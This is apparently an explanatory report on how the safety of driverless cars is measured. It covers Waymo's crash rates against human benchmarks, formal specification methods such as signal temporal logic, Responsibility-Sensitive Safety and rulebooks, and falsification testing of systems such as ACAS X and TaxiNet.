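The step from 736 crashes to 159 matters most. The three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the robotaxi's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They counted any crash with an airbag deployment as reportable, but generally not one where someone complained of pain and left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and included both groups, which make up 22% of the 736.

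Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so the rate is

$$\frac{64}{50} = 1.28 \text{ crashes per million miles.}$$

A count of 64 partly reflects luck. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for the long-run average is 49 to 82. Dividing by 50 million miles gives about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 900,509 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

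The filtering affects this result far more than chance does. Before filtering, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the human rate. Counting only the 25 crashes that the researchers marked "yes" gives 0.5 per million miles, 88% below the human rate. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate if the researchers had been wrong to leave out 139 of the 308 driverless crashes they excluded.

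Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found them in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of those they dismissed. They take this as evidence that their count is, if anything, too high. That is doubtful, because they dismissed so many crashes that 16% of them is still a large number. If the same percentages hold for driverless Waymo cars, the police were involved in about 83 crashes, more than the 64 counted. A robotaxi may attract police attention that an ordinary car would not, but even 83 crashes would leave Waymo's rate 59% below the human one.

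### Large differences between cities

The overall figure hides a wide spread, shown here for all crashes that people would or might report.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |

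IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the Austin figure as 4%, while the preprint's text gives it as 3%. Either figure is almost uninformative, because two crashes in little more than half a million miles are compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. San Francisco has much more data, but the Poisson interval for Waymo still reaches 2.3 crashes per million miles, just below the human rate of 2.4.

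Reporting habits probably explain part of the San Francisco result. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human crashes in the police data there, compared with 29% in Phoenix. It seems more likely that many minor crashes in San Francisco never reach the police records than that drivers there have fewer of them. If many crashes are missing, the 35% figure understates Waymo's advantage. For injury crashes alone, the same data show a 76% reduction in San Francisco. The Phoenix figure may instead overstate Waymo's advantage, because Arizona requires a police report at $300 of damage, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000.

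### Did Waymo choose a favourable benchmark?

A company that chooses its own benchmark could choose one that makes its cars look safer. The IIHS study offers a partial check. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, almost the same as the 82% on Waymo's dashboard, but the underlying rates differ greatly. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while the IIHS study reports 0.28 and 1.49.

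Much of the difference between the two human benchmarks comes from the correction for unreported crashes. Applying Waymo's 47% increase to the IIHS figures gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, close to the 1.95 and 2.49 that Waymo uses. For San Francisco it gives 1.87, but Waymo uses 6.71. This is probably because IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives extra weight to the busy districts where its cars spend most of their time. That weighting is reasonable in principle, but it makes the 90% reduction Waymo reports for San Francisco depend heavily on a model of where crashes happen.

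The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, and the reduction there is 82%.

### Were the roads easier, or the cars simply newer?

Both comparisons leave out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use during the IIHS study period, but they can't account for every other difference in driving conditions. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24%). Crashes in slower traffic tend to be less severe, so fewer of them would be worth reporting. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for humans. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a benchmark matched for time of day might be more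 favorable to Waymo. Nobody has published human mileage in enough detail to settle this.

According to Infobae, critics also object to comparing a new car full of sensors with the average car on the road, which may be old and have a distracted driver. They argue that this comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers overall. Against the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars account for very little of the gap.

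The average human driver is still a modest standard, since the average includes drunk, tired and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that their comparison shows how people actually drive, not how well a person could. An attentive, sober driver would be harder to beat, but researchers don't know how many miles such drivers cover, so they can't calculate their crash rate.

About half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This helps lower the injury rate, but it can't explain the similar fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

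### Who caused the crashes?

Neither comparison accounts for fault, which is hard to judge from a crash count. For example, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report on a Tucson news site, describes a fatal crash in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off.

Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. Counting only those crashes could understate Waymo's role, because the companies' descriptions may favour their own cars, and a car that brakes oddly can cause a collision without being blamed. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often. The 40% difference could be due to chance, since the interval runs from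 65% fewer to 3% more, but the data show no sign that Waymo's braking causes extra collisions.

In this study, being hit from behind accounts for 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's share is higher only because other kinds of crash have fallen further. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving, and its results need the same care, because a type of crash can make up a larger share of the total while happening less often per mile.

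### How current are the results?

The IIHS data stop at the end of 2024, and Waymo has changed its software since then. The dashboard has newer data, but it pools every version the company has run without a driver, so a bad release could easily go unnoticed in the average. If one version doubled the injury rate over its first 10 million miles, it would add about seven crashes and raise the dashboard's overall rate from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. Waymo replies that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, and that it decides whether a new version is ready by testing it before release. Waymo is right about the statistics, but that also means the dashboard can't serve as an early warning.

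There is no published crash rate for Waymo's driverless cars on freeways, where 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS study areas occurred. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, calculated human freeway benchmarks to compare with Waymo's cars. All five authors work for Waymo, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles to use the benchmarks yet. Those miles may accumulate slowly, because Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars deal with construction sites.

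### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

NHTSA doesn't require companies to report their driverless mileage. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily but, according to IIHS, other companies do not. The federal reports for 2021 to 2024 include 53 crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and Teoh and colleagues thought ten of them might have warranted a police report. Ten crashes would be a rate of 5 per million miles if Zoox had driven 2 million miles, which is worse than the human average, but only 0.5 per million if it had driven 20 million, which is better than Waymo's rate. Without the mileage, the crash count is consistent with either conclusion. The same applies to Cruise's 41 driverless crashes, although a larger share of its crashes were serious enough to report to police (35%, compared with 18% for Waymo).

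Even the number of Tesla crashes is in doubt, because the company apparently failed to report past crashes on time. NHTSA is investigating why, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). Tesla's taxi service has run in Austin for more than a year and has spread to five other cities in Texas and Florida. In September 2026, Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA began an audit the next day to check whether it meets federal rules.

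Chinese companies such as Baidu run driverless taxis in several cities in China, but NHTSA's reporting order covers only US roads. Neither the federal data nor Waymo's results can show how often those taxis crash in China.

In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report monthly mileage by location. It also asked for one up-to-date record per crash and an end to reports whose descriptions are entirely blacked out. Reading hundreds of descriptions by hand was already slow for data ending in 2024, and the number of crashes grows as fleets expand.

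### Dangerous behaviour without a crash

Even with complete mileage data, crash rates would leave out violations that have not yet hurt anyone. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, drove into floodwater or held up an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout, the injury rate stayed the same. Koopman argues, as Infobae reports, that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. The school-bus case supports his concern. A child seldom steps out just as a car goes by, so a fleet could pass many stopped buses before the problem showed up in its crash rate.

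## How is correct behaviour written down so that a test can check it?

A tester who counted only crashes would have scored Waymo's trips past stopped school buses as successes. To catch such behaviour before it hurts anyone, the tester needs a specification that a program can check against the record of a run. "Do not hurt people" is too vague for that. Even "never crash" is not enough, as researchers at Toyota Research Institute of North America point out in their slides. It needs an exception for collisions that other drivers cause and no software could avoid.

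### From a hazard to a condition

Engineers use hazard analysis to turn a safety goal into a condition that a test can check. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts name a loss they want to prevent and a hazard, which is a system state that could lead to that loss. They then ask how each command the software can give could cause the hazard. The command might be missing, come when it shouldn't, come at the wrong time, or last too long or stop too soon.

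In the school bus example, the loss is an injured child, and the hazard is a car moving past the bus while children may be crossing. The table shows the method applied to the command to brake and stay stopped.

| Fault in the command | Result at the bus | Condition a test can check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car drives past | The car's speed falls below 0.1 m/s while the bus is signalling |
| Given without need | The car blocks traffic for a bus with its lights off | The car doesn't stop for a bus that isn't signalling |
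| Too late | The car stops beside the bus door | The car stops at least a set distance short of the bus |
| Released too soon | The car stops, then drives past | Once stopped, the car stays below 0.1 m/s while the bus is signalling |

Waymo's school-bus recall mainly concerned cars that moved off too soon. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again before it had turned off its red lights or pulled in its stop arm. A test that checked only whether the car stopped would have missed this fault in every car that came to a halt first.

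ISO 21448 addresses functional insufficiencies, such as this one and the Cruise car's pullover. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. The engineers reduce the known unsafe scenarios and look for undiscovered ones. Working through the possible faults of each command helps with that search, but only for hazards someone has thought to name.

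### Signal temporal logic

Engineers often write the resulting conditions in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about measured quantities over time. Its building blocks are comparisons, such as "speed is below 0.1 m/s", and its operators place them in time:

- **Always** ($\Box$): the condition holds at every moment of a stated period.
- **Eventually** ($\Diamond$): it holds at some moment of the period.
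- **Until** ($\mathcal{U}$): one condition holds up to the moment when another becomes true.

Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time:

$$\Box\,\neg(d_h < 500 \wedge d_v < 100)$$

A formula like this gives a verdict of pass or fail. It also gives a robustness, a number for how far the run was from the opposite verdict. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, present a software library that computes it. A comparison scores its margin, so a speed of 0.04 m/s scores 0.06 against a limit of 0.1. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the period, because one bad moment is enough to break the rule, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For "until", the calculation combines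 these steps:

$$\rho(\psi_1\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi_2) = \max_{t'}\,\min\Big(\rho(\psi_2, t'),\ \min_{t'' < t'} \rho(\psi_1, t'')\Big)$$

For each moment $t'$ at which the awaited condition $\psi_2$ might become true, the program finds the worst margin up to that point. It then keeps the best of these margins.

Suppose the two aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet apart vertically at their closest. Meeting either the 500-foot horizontal minimum or the 100-foot vertical minimum is enough, so the score is the larger of $450 - 500 = -50$ and $180 - 100 = 80$. The aircraft meet the requirement with 80 feet to spare.

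### The bus rule, worked through

A bus signals from second 0 to second 6 while a car approaches, stops and drives on.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 minus speed | −4.9 | −1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −3.9 |

The check "did it stop?" is $\Diamond_{[0,6]}(v < 0.1)$. Its robustness is the largest number in the bottom row, 0.1, so the car passes. The rule "once stopped, stay below 0.1 m/s while the bus signals" applies from second 2, when the car first stops. Its robustness is the smallest number from there on:

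$$\min_{2 \le t \le 6}\,(0.1 - v(t)) = 0.1 - 4 = -3.9 \text{ m/s}$$

The car fails, and the score shows that its speed went 3.9 m/s over the limit.

This calculation assumes the car has stopped. A tester who puts the whole rule into one formula, "always, if the car is stopped, then it stays stopped while the bus signals", gets a different score. In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", and an "or" statement gets the larger of its two scores. At second 2, "not stopped" scores −0.1 and "stays stopped" scores −3.9, so the formula scores only −0.1. The car still fails, but seemingly by a small margin, because if it had moved slightly faster at seconds 2 and 3, it would never have counted as stopped and the rule would not have applied.

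A car that drives past the bus at a steady 5 m/s scores +4.9 under the same formula and comfortably passes the test, because the rule only covers what a car does after it stops. In the first known event behind Waymo's recall, a car slowed to 5 mph and carried on. A tester therefore needs both the check that the car stops and the rule that it stays stopped.

Yamaguchi and colleagues address a similar problem in systems that must answer a request. Their library can separate a system's inputs from its outputs, hold the request fixed, and score only the outputs. In one of their examples, this changes the score from −1 to −2, which is the actual shortfall in the response. The library can also flag runs in which no request came, so that a tester doesn't mistake an idle system for a compliant one.

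Robustness also ignores duration because it records only the worst moment. A car that rolls at 4 m/s for one second scores the same as one that does so for a minute. Corso and colleagues warn that when a rule combines several quantities, those with large numerical values can dominate the score. This matters most when search algorithms use robustness to find failures.

### A safe distance, and what it assumes

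The bus rule needs only the car's own speed and the state of the bus's signals. A rule about moving traffic also needs assumptions about what other drivers will do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the best-known attempt at such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology. RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash, because no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, can't escape a neighbour who swerves into it.

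The three researchers start from five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. They then turn these into mathematics. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\tau)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

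or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\tau$ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows the rear car to accelerate at up to $a$ during that time, and then requires it to brake at $b_r$ or harder. It assumes that the front car brakes no harder than $b_f$. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

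Koopman and colleagues calculated distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of up to 0.3 g, where 1 g is 9.81 m/s². If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g and the front car at no more than 1 g, the terms are

$$12.5 + 0.4 + 59.5 - 31.9 = 40.5 \text{ metres,}$$

or about 1.6 seconds of driving. When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must respond by braking at $b_r$ or harder once its response time is over, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of the proof for motion along the lane, built with a theorem-proving program.

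RSS can fail when its assumptions are wrong. If the front car hits a fallen boulder and stops instantly, the last term disappears and the rear car needs 72.4 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g while the front car has good grip, it needs 695 metres. Nobody would accept gaps that long on a dry road, but a car that assumes a dry road will be far too close when it meets ice.

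Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their final positions. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, and the front car can brake at 0.3 g and the rear car at 0.6 g. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car needs less room to stop. But during its response time, the rear car is still speeding up while the front car slows down, so it needs a gap of 2.2 metres to avoid contact. The original proof had assumed that the front car could brake harder than the rear car. Koopman and colleagues published a corrected formula, in work funded by Intel, Mobileye's owner.

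They handle ice and slopes by dividing the operating domain into many small ones, such as "flat, dry road" or "possible ice on a hill", and calculating a safe distance for each. The calculation is certain within each domain, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified which domain it is in. That question is more manageable, but answering it depends on perception, which the formula was meant to keep out of the proof.

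RSS's parameters also involve a social choice. A larger value of $b_f$ covers more emergencies but makes the car more timid, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

### When rules conflict

A car sometimes can't obey all its rules at once. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the driverless-car company nuTonomy used to handle these conflicts. A run gets a violation score for each rule, which is zero if the run complies and rises with the severity of the breach. The developers rank the rules. One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on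 a higher-ranked rule.

The scores should reflect how serious a violation is, because the car may have to break a rule. If any speed above a limit of 45 km/h scores 1, a car that has to reach 46 km/h gets the same score if it reaches 80. Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the greatest excess speed. This also accounts for how long the violation lasts, which robustness does not measure.

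One of their examples is an obstacle in the car's lane, with these options (they include another, longer way round):

| Path | Blocked | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up behind it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | Yes | No |
| Cross the line and pass with room | No | No | Yes |

The "don't get blocked" rule ranks highest, and the clearance and lane-keeping rules are at first unranked relative to each other, so the car may either squeeze past or cross the line. Ranking clearance above lane-keeping makes the car cross the line, and the opposite order makes it squeeze past.

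If the obstacle is a cyclist, keeping clearance should plainly outrank staying within the painted line. But an order that ranks "don't get blocked" highest, though it suits a parked van, endangers a cyclist. When oncoming traffic makes crossing the line unsafe, the car will squeeze past the cyclist when it should wait.

Waymo's recall involved a similar mistake on real roads. The company had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, some cars that were correctly waiting for a bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo's fix stopped the rule against holding up other vehicles from overriding the rule to stay put. The rule against holding up vehicles had existed before that release without causing this behaviour, so testing each rule separately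 would probably have missed the problem. A test had to create a scene in which both rules applied and required opposite actions.

Ranking becomes harder when every option ends in a collision. Censi and colleagues consider a car that must either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They put avoiding at-fault collisions ahead of avoiding other collisions, so the car hits the obstacle. If the obstacle were a fallen cyclist and the car would not be legally at fault for hitting them, the same ranking would make the car run over the cyclist, even if swerving would cause only a minor scrape. Censi and colleagues also suggest scoring collisions by the energy transferred to human bodies, and ranking that rule first could reverse the decision. The mathematics works with either order, and they would ideally have national regulators set the priorities after public debate.

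More recently, *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) used strictly ranked STL rules to choose a car's path.

### Specifying perception by its effects

All these rules rely on facts such as "the bus is signalling" or "there is a cyclist ahead", which the car has to obtain from its sensors. A rule for the detector itself, such as "report a pedestrian whenever there is one in the image", would need a definition of a pedestrian in pixels, which nobody can give. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) note in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* that researchers have no agreed definition of correctness for such a component. Checking every possible image is also impossible, because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ different forms.

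They therefore wrote the specification for the whole system. Their test case was a simulated car with automatic emergency braking, approaching a stationary vehicle. The rule was $\Box(\text{distance} > 0)$, meaning that the distance between them must always stay above zero. Radar measured distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the car relied on a neural network to recognise the vehicle in camera images and trigger a warning.

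The researchers replaced the network with an imaginary one that was always right, then with one that was always wrong, and ran the simulation with each from many starting speeds and distances. If the car avoids a collision even with the network that is always wrong, recognition errors are harmless from that starting point. If it crashes even with perfect recognition, a better network wouldn't help. The network's errors matter only from starting points where the car is safe with the first network and crashes with the second, which the researchers call the region of uncertainty.

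They then looked for images within that region that AlexNet, a real network, got wrong. It tended to miss a vehicle in the middle of the road in dim light. When the car started at 25 mph from 40 metres away, such a mistake led to a collision, with a robustness of −24.60. At the same speed from 45 metres, the car came no closer than 7.67 metres to the vehicle despite the mistake.

This approach avoids having to define a vehicle in pixels, but only because the simulator provides every object's position. On a real road, the distance in the rule comes from the car's own sensors. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the checking program uses the same detector, the program will report that the car kept its distance even if it hits the pedestrian. Testers need an independent record of the scene, such as hand-labelled video or measurements from a test track. The region of uncertainty also depends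 on the braking system, so testers must recalculate it if the brakes change.

### What formal rules miss

The main argument for formal rules is that they make tests repeatable. Two testers with the same recording and the same formula will both get −3.9, and they can apply the formula unchanged to the next software release. Checking a formal rule can also be fast. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a car is at least two seconds from a collision with the vehicle in front, and each check took well under a millisecond.

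Critics object that formal rules capture whatever is easy to state, and the two-second rule is a good example. In one test, a car travelling at 5 m/s had to choose between two lanes. The vehicle ahead in the right lane was about 5.5 metres away and moving at 2 m/s, so a collision was 1.8 seconds away and the program reported a violation. The vehicle in the left lane was equally close but moving at 5 m/s, so the gap wasn't shrinking and the program classed that lane as safe. By the same reasoning, a car following 5 metres behind another would pass with both at 90 km/h, although RSS, which is also a precise formula for not hitting the car in front, would require 40.5 metres. The two-second check assumes that other vehicles keep their current acceleration, and Labzhaniia and colleagues acknowledge that its results hold only under that assumption.

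Courtesy is harder to write down, but leaving it out causes problems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could avoid making other drivers adjust by changing lanes only into very large gaps, but in most places it would block traffic. Local habits can also contradict the law. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. A car that followed only the legal right of way would drive straight at the turning car. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some preferences, such as how much room to leave, from local driving data, while ranking the safety rules above them.

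Local law is easier to handle because it is already written down. Censi and colleagues propose a shared set of rules with additions for each jurisdiction. Labzhaniia and colleagues list earlier projects that put traffic law into temporal logic, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) sets out a procedure for translating traffic rules from ordinary language into the logic programming language Prolog. However, translation can't settle what the law leaves open. For example, the law requires "reasonable care", and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the meaning of this term changes over time and through court decisions. RSS is one interpretation of that duty.

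These objections are strong against treating a set of formulas as a complete definition of good driving, but much weaker against using a formula to detect a particular fault. A car that drives off while a school bus is signalling has failed, even if it was courteous otherwise. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the formulas cover only what somebody thought to write down.

Context is probably the hardest part to write down. Koopman and colleagues consider a street lined with parked cars, any of which might hide a child. If a driverless car treated every parked car as if a child were about to run out, traffic would stop. They propose adjusting the car's caution to the evidence: little concern in the middle of the night, more when children are nearby, and a very low speed when a ball rolls into the road. A program could check each of these conditions, but Koopman and colleagues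 leave how to manage the transitions between them to future work.

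## How do testers search for failures before deployment?

Once a program can score a run against a rule, testers can search for runs that break the rule. They do this in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody and they can repeat any run exactly. The basic method is falsification, which looks for any failure at all.

### Six runs at a crossing

In falsification, the tester decides what may vary and within what limits, then runs the simulator with one set of values. The tester then computes the run's robustness, a score for how far the run was from breaking the rule or, if it broke the rule, how badly. An optimiser, a program that looks for the lowest score, proposes the next set of values, and the process repeats.

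Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 8 m/s. It travels 4 metres during a half-second reaction time and another 4 while braking at 8 m/s², so it needs 8 metres to stop. A pedestrian leaves the kerb 3 metres from the car's lane, walks at a steady speed, and stops on entering the lane. A flaw in the software makes it ignore the pedestrian until that moment. The tester varies the car's distance from the crossing when the pedestrian leaves the kerb ($g$, from 5 to 40 metres) and the walking speed ($w$, from 0.5 to 3 m/s).

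The pedestrian reaches the lane after $3/w$ seconds, during which the car covers $24/w$ metres. The front of the car is then $D = g - 24/w$ metres from the crossing. The run is safe if the car can still stop, or if its whole 5-metre length has already gone past. The robustness is the larger of these two margins:

$$\rho = \max(D - 8,\; -D - 5).$$

| Run | Car's distance $g$ (m) | Walking speed $w$ (m/s) | $D$ (m) | Robustness |
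|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.0 | 28 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 2.4 | 30 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.0 | 18 | 10 |
| 4 | 30 | 1.5 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.8 | −10 | 5 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.2 | 0 | −5 |

Run 2 raised the score, so the optimiser went back to run 1 and changed the distance instead. In run 5, unlike in the other safe runs, the car had already passed when the pedestrian reached the lane. In run 6, the car's front reached the crossing just as the pedestrian stepped into the lane. If the car had reacted when the pedestrian left the kerb, it would have stopped with 12 metres to spare, so the search found a real flaw.

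Random trials would have found this flaw just as quickly, because about a third of the combinations fail. Directed search is worth the extra effort when failures are rare or many quantities vary at once. Corso and colleagues group the algorithms into three families. One treats the whole run as a single set of numbers to optimise, as in this example. Another grows a tree of partial runs towards a failure, and the third trains a program to choose disturbances as the run unfolds.

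### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing belongs to the last of these families. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the tester as a decision-maker who picks a new disturbance at every step, such as a pilot's next turn or a pedestrian's next movement. A learning program takes the tester's place and tries to collect as much reward as possible over a run:

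$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -m & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $m$ is the miss distance, meaning how close the run came to a failure, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ when the simulation is in state $s$. The miss distance guides the program before it finds a failure, because a run that comes close to failing is penalized less than one that doesn't. Once the program has found a failure, it spends the rest of the search looking for a more likely one.

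The logarithm works because adding the logarithms of the steps' probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. Suppose one failure takes ten steps, nine with a probability of 0.5 and one with a probability of 0.01. Its logarithms add up to −10.8. For a failure that takes ten steps of probability 0.01, they add up to −46.1. The program therefore ranks the first failure higher, since it needs only one unlikely step.

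Lee and colleagues include likelihood because a tester can almost always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no software can prevent that collision. Knowing that such a failure is possible doesn't help an engineer improve the system. Likelihood also matters when fixing one failure would make the system worse in other situations. A collision avoidance system that warned pilots earlier would prevent some far-fetched collisions, but it would also raise more unnecessary alarms on ordinary flights. However, the method depends on $p$, and a poor model of how people behave will rank the failures in the wrong order.

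### ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace it, and the standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. Lee and colleagues were on the validation team during development, and the FAA gave them prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state they could not see.

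They solved this problem by controlling only the seeds, the starting numbers for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the search could replay a promising encounter up to a chosen moment and then try a different continuation. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

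In 100 searches with two aircraft, each starting from a different situation, the program found a near mid-air collision in 18. With three aircraft, it found a near mid-air collision in 25 of 100 searches. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft situations.

The 18% does not measure how often ACAS X fails in use, because the starting situations were already likely to lead to a near-collision and the search then chose the pilots' manoeuvres to make one more likely. Lee and colleagues also quote FAA figures from nearly six million encounters simulated without such a search. A later prototype had a near mid-air collision in about 0.017% of them, compared with 0.022% for TCAS.

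The clearest design fault appeared in encounters between three aircraft. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, so one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. That aircraft normally stays level while the others fly around it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the system instructed them all to climb at the same rate, which left them no further apart in height. Because the ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, the result is good evidence that the method finds real faults but weaker evidence that it finds new ones.

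Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting situations, and 28 of these 27,000 runs contained such a failure. When they swapped the two systems, they found 39 cases in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. Random simulations had also favoured ACAS X. The searches simulated noiseless sensors and pilots who followed every instruction exactly after a fixed delay, so they could not find failures caused by radar errors or by pilots refusing an instruction.

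### TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing system

TaxiNet steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the wing, and a conventional controller turns the estimates into steering. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane using VerifAI, a toolkit for falsification and debugging.

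The testers varied six quantities: the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, they gave it ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and required it to stay there until the 30-second run ended. Random sampling was enough to find failures. Across more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement in only 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%.

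To find out why the system failed, the researchers plotted the scores against each quantity. The system did badly in the early morning and at one stretch of the runway, where a second runway crossed it and hid the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and when the researchers switched shadows off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also replayed the failures with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate. Every run then met the rule, which showed that the failures came from the network rather than the controller.

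Fremont and colleagues next trained new versions of the network on the same number of images, chosen in different ways.

| Training images | Runs that met the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the weakest stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

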